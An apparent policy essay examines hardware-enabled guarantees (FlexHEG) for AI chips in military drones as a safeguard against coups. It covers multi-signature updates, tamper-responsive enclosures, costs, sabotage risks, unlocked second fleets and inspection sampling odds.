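*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two main parts. The first is a small "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, which monitors what goes in and out and can block work that breaks the rules. The second is a sealed enclosure around both chips. If someone tries to open it, it wipes the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip, much as a modern PAL disables its weapon.

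The rules can change, but only with enough signatures. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the processor computes the hash of a proposed update, counts the valid signatures from different people on its list, and installs the update only if the count reaches the threshold. (A threshold signature could also work.) Adjusting a number within a fixed range might take a small majority, while replacing the whole system might take a supermajority. The processor can also require a new update regularly, for example every three months, and stop the chip if none arrives, so the owner can't avoid new rules by refusing to install them.

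An update can change who has to sign the next one, which would be risky in a drone. A ruler who won over enough key-holders once could install loyal replacements and never have to persuade anyone again. Making the list of key-holders permanent would prevent this, but then nobody could replace one who died. It would be better to require more signatures for a change to the list than for any other change, and to have the processor itself count down the 90 days before the new names take effect.

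The researchers say little about domestic use, but a footnote in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI in effect controls the country. Strong hardware guarantees could then help keep the military under democratic, civilian control.

Drones also raise their own problem, because somebody could replace the locked chip with an ordinary one. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this in a conflict "a very difficult problem". Designers could make the motors and the gun accept commands only from the original chip, so a ruler would have to replace those parts too. At some point, building a new drone would be easier.

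### How far along it is, and what it would cost

FlexHEG was still mostly a design in 2025. A prototype could measure a chip's power use, but it was far from a sealed device that follows a quorum's instructions. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. If engineers could add the parts to existing chips, deployment might take two to four years. Otherwise, chipmakers would need one to four years to change their designs, and the older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of leading AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A government that replaces its drones every few years would face a similar wait.

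Nobody has measured how much the lock would add to the price of each chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would tolerate an increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. An increase of 5 per cent would add $1,000 to the price of a $20,000 drone, or $10 million for 10,000 drones, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

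Security is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on the market with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken any of them. Even so, they think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they can't say how much it would have to spend on each device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that AI chips run hot, so the enclosure has to let heat out without becoming easier to break into, and that parts that serve as locks would attract more attackers than they do now. A drone's chip should be easier to cool than one in a data centre, but its enclosure would have to survive rain, vibration and hard landings.

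### Why a military might refuse it

A general has good reason to dislike a device that can disable his own weapons, since a hard landing might set off the tamper response in the middle of a battle. Wiping the keys would do less harm than destroying the chip, because a depot could restore the keys with the key-holders' approval, but the drone would still be out of action for days.

Compulsory updates are another worry, because the whole fleet shuts down if the key-holders can't agree on one. Designers could exempt a few basic functions from the shutdown, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Petrie and Aarne consider a similar guaranteed minimum for AI chips, but warn that if someone found a security flaw in it, nobody could fix the flaw without the owner's cooperation.

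An enemy might also sabotage the lock. Petrie and Aarne describe how a state that took part in the design could hide a way to shut the chips down by a signal or a timer. It could also cause small, unpredictable errors, as the Stuxnet worm did when it damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The defences the designers propose include separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Three processors from different manufacturers could also vote on each decision, so that one compromised processor couldn't decide alone, although this gives an enemy more suppliers to infiltrate.

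The researchers would also publish the design and the factory checks so that outsiders can look for flaws. They argue that secrecy would help little, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which will know the system anyway. A ruler who has the drawings would also know the system, but a foreign army would not. So for drones, it may be wiser to show the full design only to experts chosen by the legislature, the courts and the opposition.

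### A second force without locks

A ruler could also leave the official fleet in its depots and build or buy another without the lock. Even a perfect lock on the first fleet would not stop the second. The second fleet would not have to be large if a few battalions were enough for past coups.

Procurement records may not reveal a fleet built without the lock. Three thousand drones at $20,000 each cost $60 million, which is less than 0.01% of an American defence budget of about $900 billion. Auditors would do better to look for the fleet's physical needs, such as depots, ammunition, spare batteries and training sites. They would also need access to secret programmes, because a ruler would probably hide the fleet in one.

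Supplier concentration helps less with controlling drones than with controlling AI training. No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, so inspectors have a good chance of noticing. For this reason, *International Security Applications* would probably not require locks on consumer chips. But a drone may need only one modest chip. Locking chips sold to the public would not solve this problem, because a chip can hardly detect whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs. Ukraine has built more than a million small drones a year during its war with Russia, many of them from parts sold openly.

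But most of those drones need a human pilot, so a ruler who relied on them would have to find thousands of willing pilots. To avoid this, he needs software that can fly and aim the drones itself, and the easiest place to get it is the official fleet. The flexHEG proposals would partly prevent this by encrypting an AI model so that it runs only on approved, locked chips. A second fleet would then need its own software. This protection is fragile, because an attacker might need to break into only one device to copy the model.

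Overseeing factories would make it harder to build unlocked machines on the official production line. *International Security Applications* suggests stationing one person from each major group of states at every facility, having someone other than the manufacturer test the devices, and distributing the finished ones at random. Within a single country, each major political party could send an inspector. Random distribution would stop a ruler from sending a tampered batch to a unit he trusts. These measures wouldn't reveal a secret factory or drones bought from an ally.

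A ruler might also keep drones and report them as lost. If a fleet normally loses 500 drones a year, the ruler could attribute another 100 losses to a busier training season. The law could require the army to hand over the wreckage. A drone that had really vanished would receive no more updates, so it would stay locked unless someone had removed the lock. Drones built without locks before the law are a similar loophole. Inspectors would have to count them and have them fitted with locks or scrapped.

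Rival states would also have their intelligence agencies look for cheating by the other side. Citizens lack this protection because their country's intelligence service works for the ruler, so they would depend more on journalists, suppliers and employees who speak up. Forethought warns that advanced AI could develop weapons without any human workers who might speak up.

### Locks that prevent and locks that delay

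Even a good lock will probably only delay a state's misuse of the machines. Unlike a lock that prevented misuse, it is useful only if somebody notices the attempt to remove it in time and can respond.

| Delay | Who might respond |
|---|---|
| Six hours | Legislators and crowds already nearby, as in Seoul |
| Five days | A trial court, as in Los Angeles and Illinois |
| 80 days | The Supreme Court, as in Illinois |
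| Six months to a year | Foreign governments, or voters if an election falls in that period |

Removing the lock takes time, but the ruler can start before he sends out the drones. If he works on it in secret for a year, the lock may have no effect on the night of the coup. The same is true if he secretly builds a second fleet without the lock. *International Security Applications* notes that states able to make their own chips could leave an agreement by gradually producing unlocked ones, and that this would give others a chance to react, but they can react only if they find out.

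The delay also depends on whether removing the lock from one drone makes it easier to remove the others. If a single flaw lets a ruler change the software on every drone, the ruler can remove all the locks at once. If each drone has its own keys and a technician needs a day to remove its lock, 50 technicians need 60 days for 3,000 drones, which gives inspectors time to catch them.

Suppose the fleet has 10,000 drones, the technicians work seven days a week, and inspectors examine 20 random drones at the end of each week and recognise any that someone has opened. The inspectors have a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one by the end of the first week, 89 per cent by the end of the second and 99 per cent by the end of the third, when the ruler has 1,050 unlocked drones. If they examine 100 drones a week, they have a 97 per cent chance of finding one in the first week, when he has only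 350. He could bar the inspectors from the depots, but doing so would also be a warning.

If the key-holders discovered that a ruler had unlocked some drones, they could refuse to sign any more orders or updates, which would leave him with only the drones he had already unlocked. But everyone else's drones would stay locked too, so only human soldiers and police could oppose him. *International Security Applications* raises a similar concern that a state that secretly escaped a treaty's rules could gain a large advantage over states still bound by them.

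Even an imperfect lock may discourage a ruler from attempting a coup. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but suggests that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. The opportunity is much less tempting if removing the lock means spending two months opening drones, with inspectors arriving every week, than if it takes a single update.
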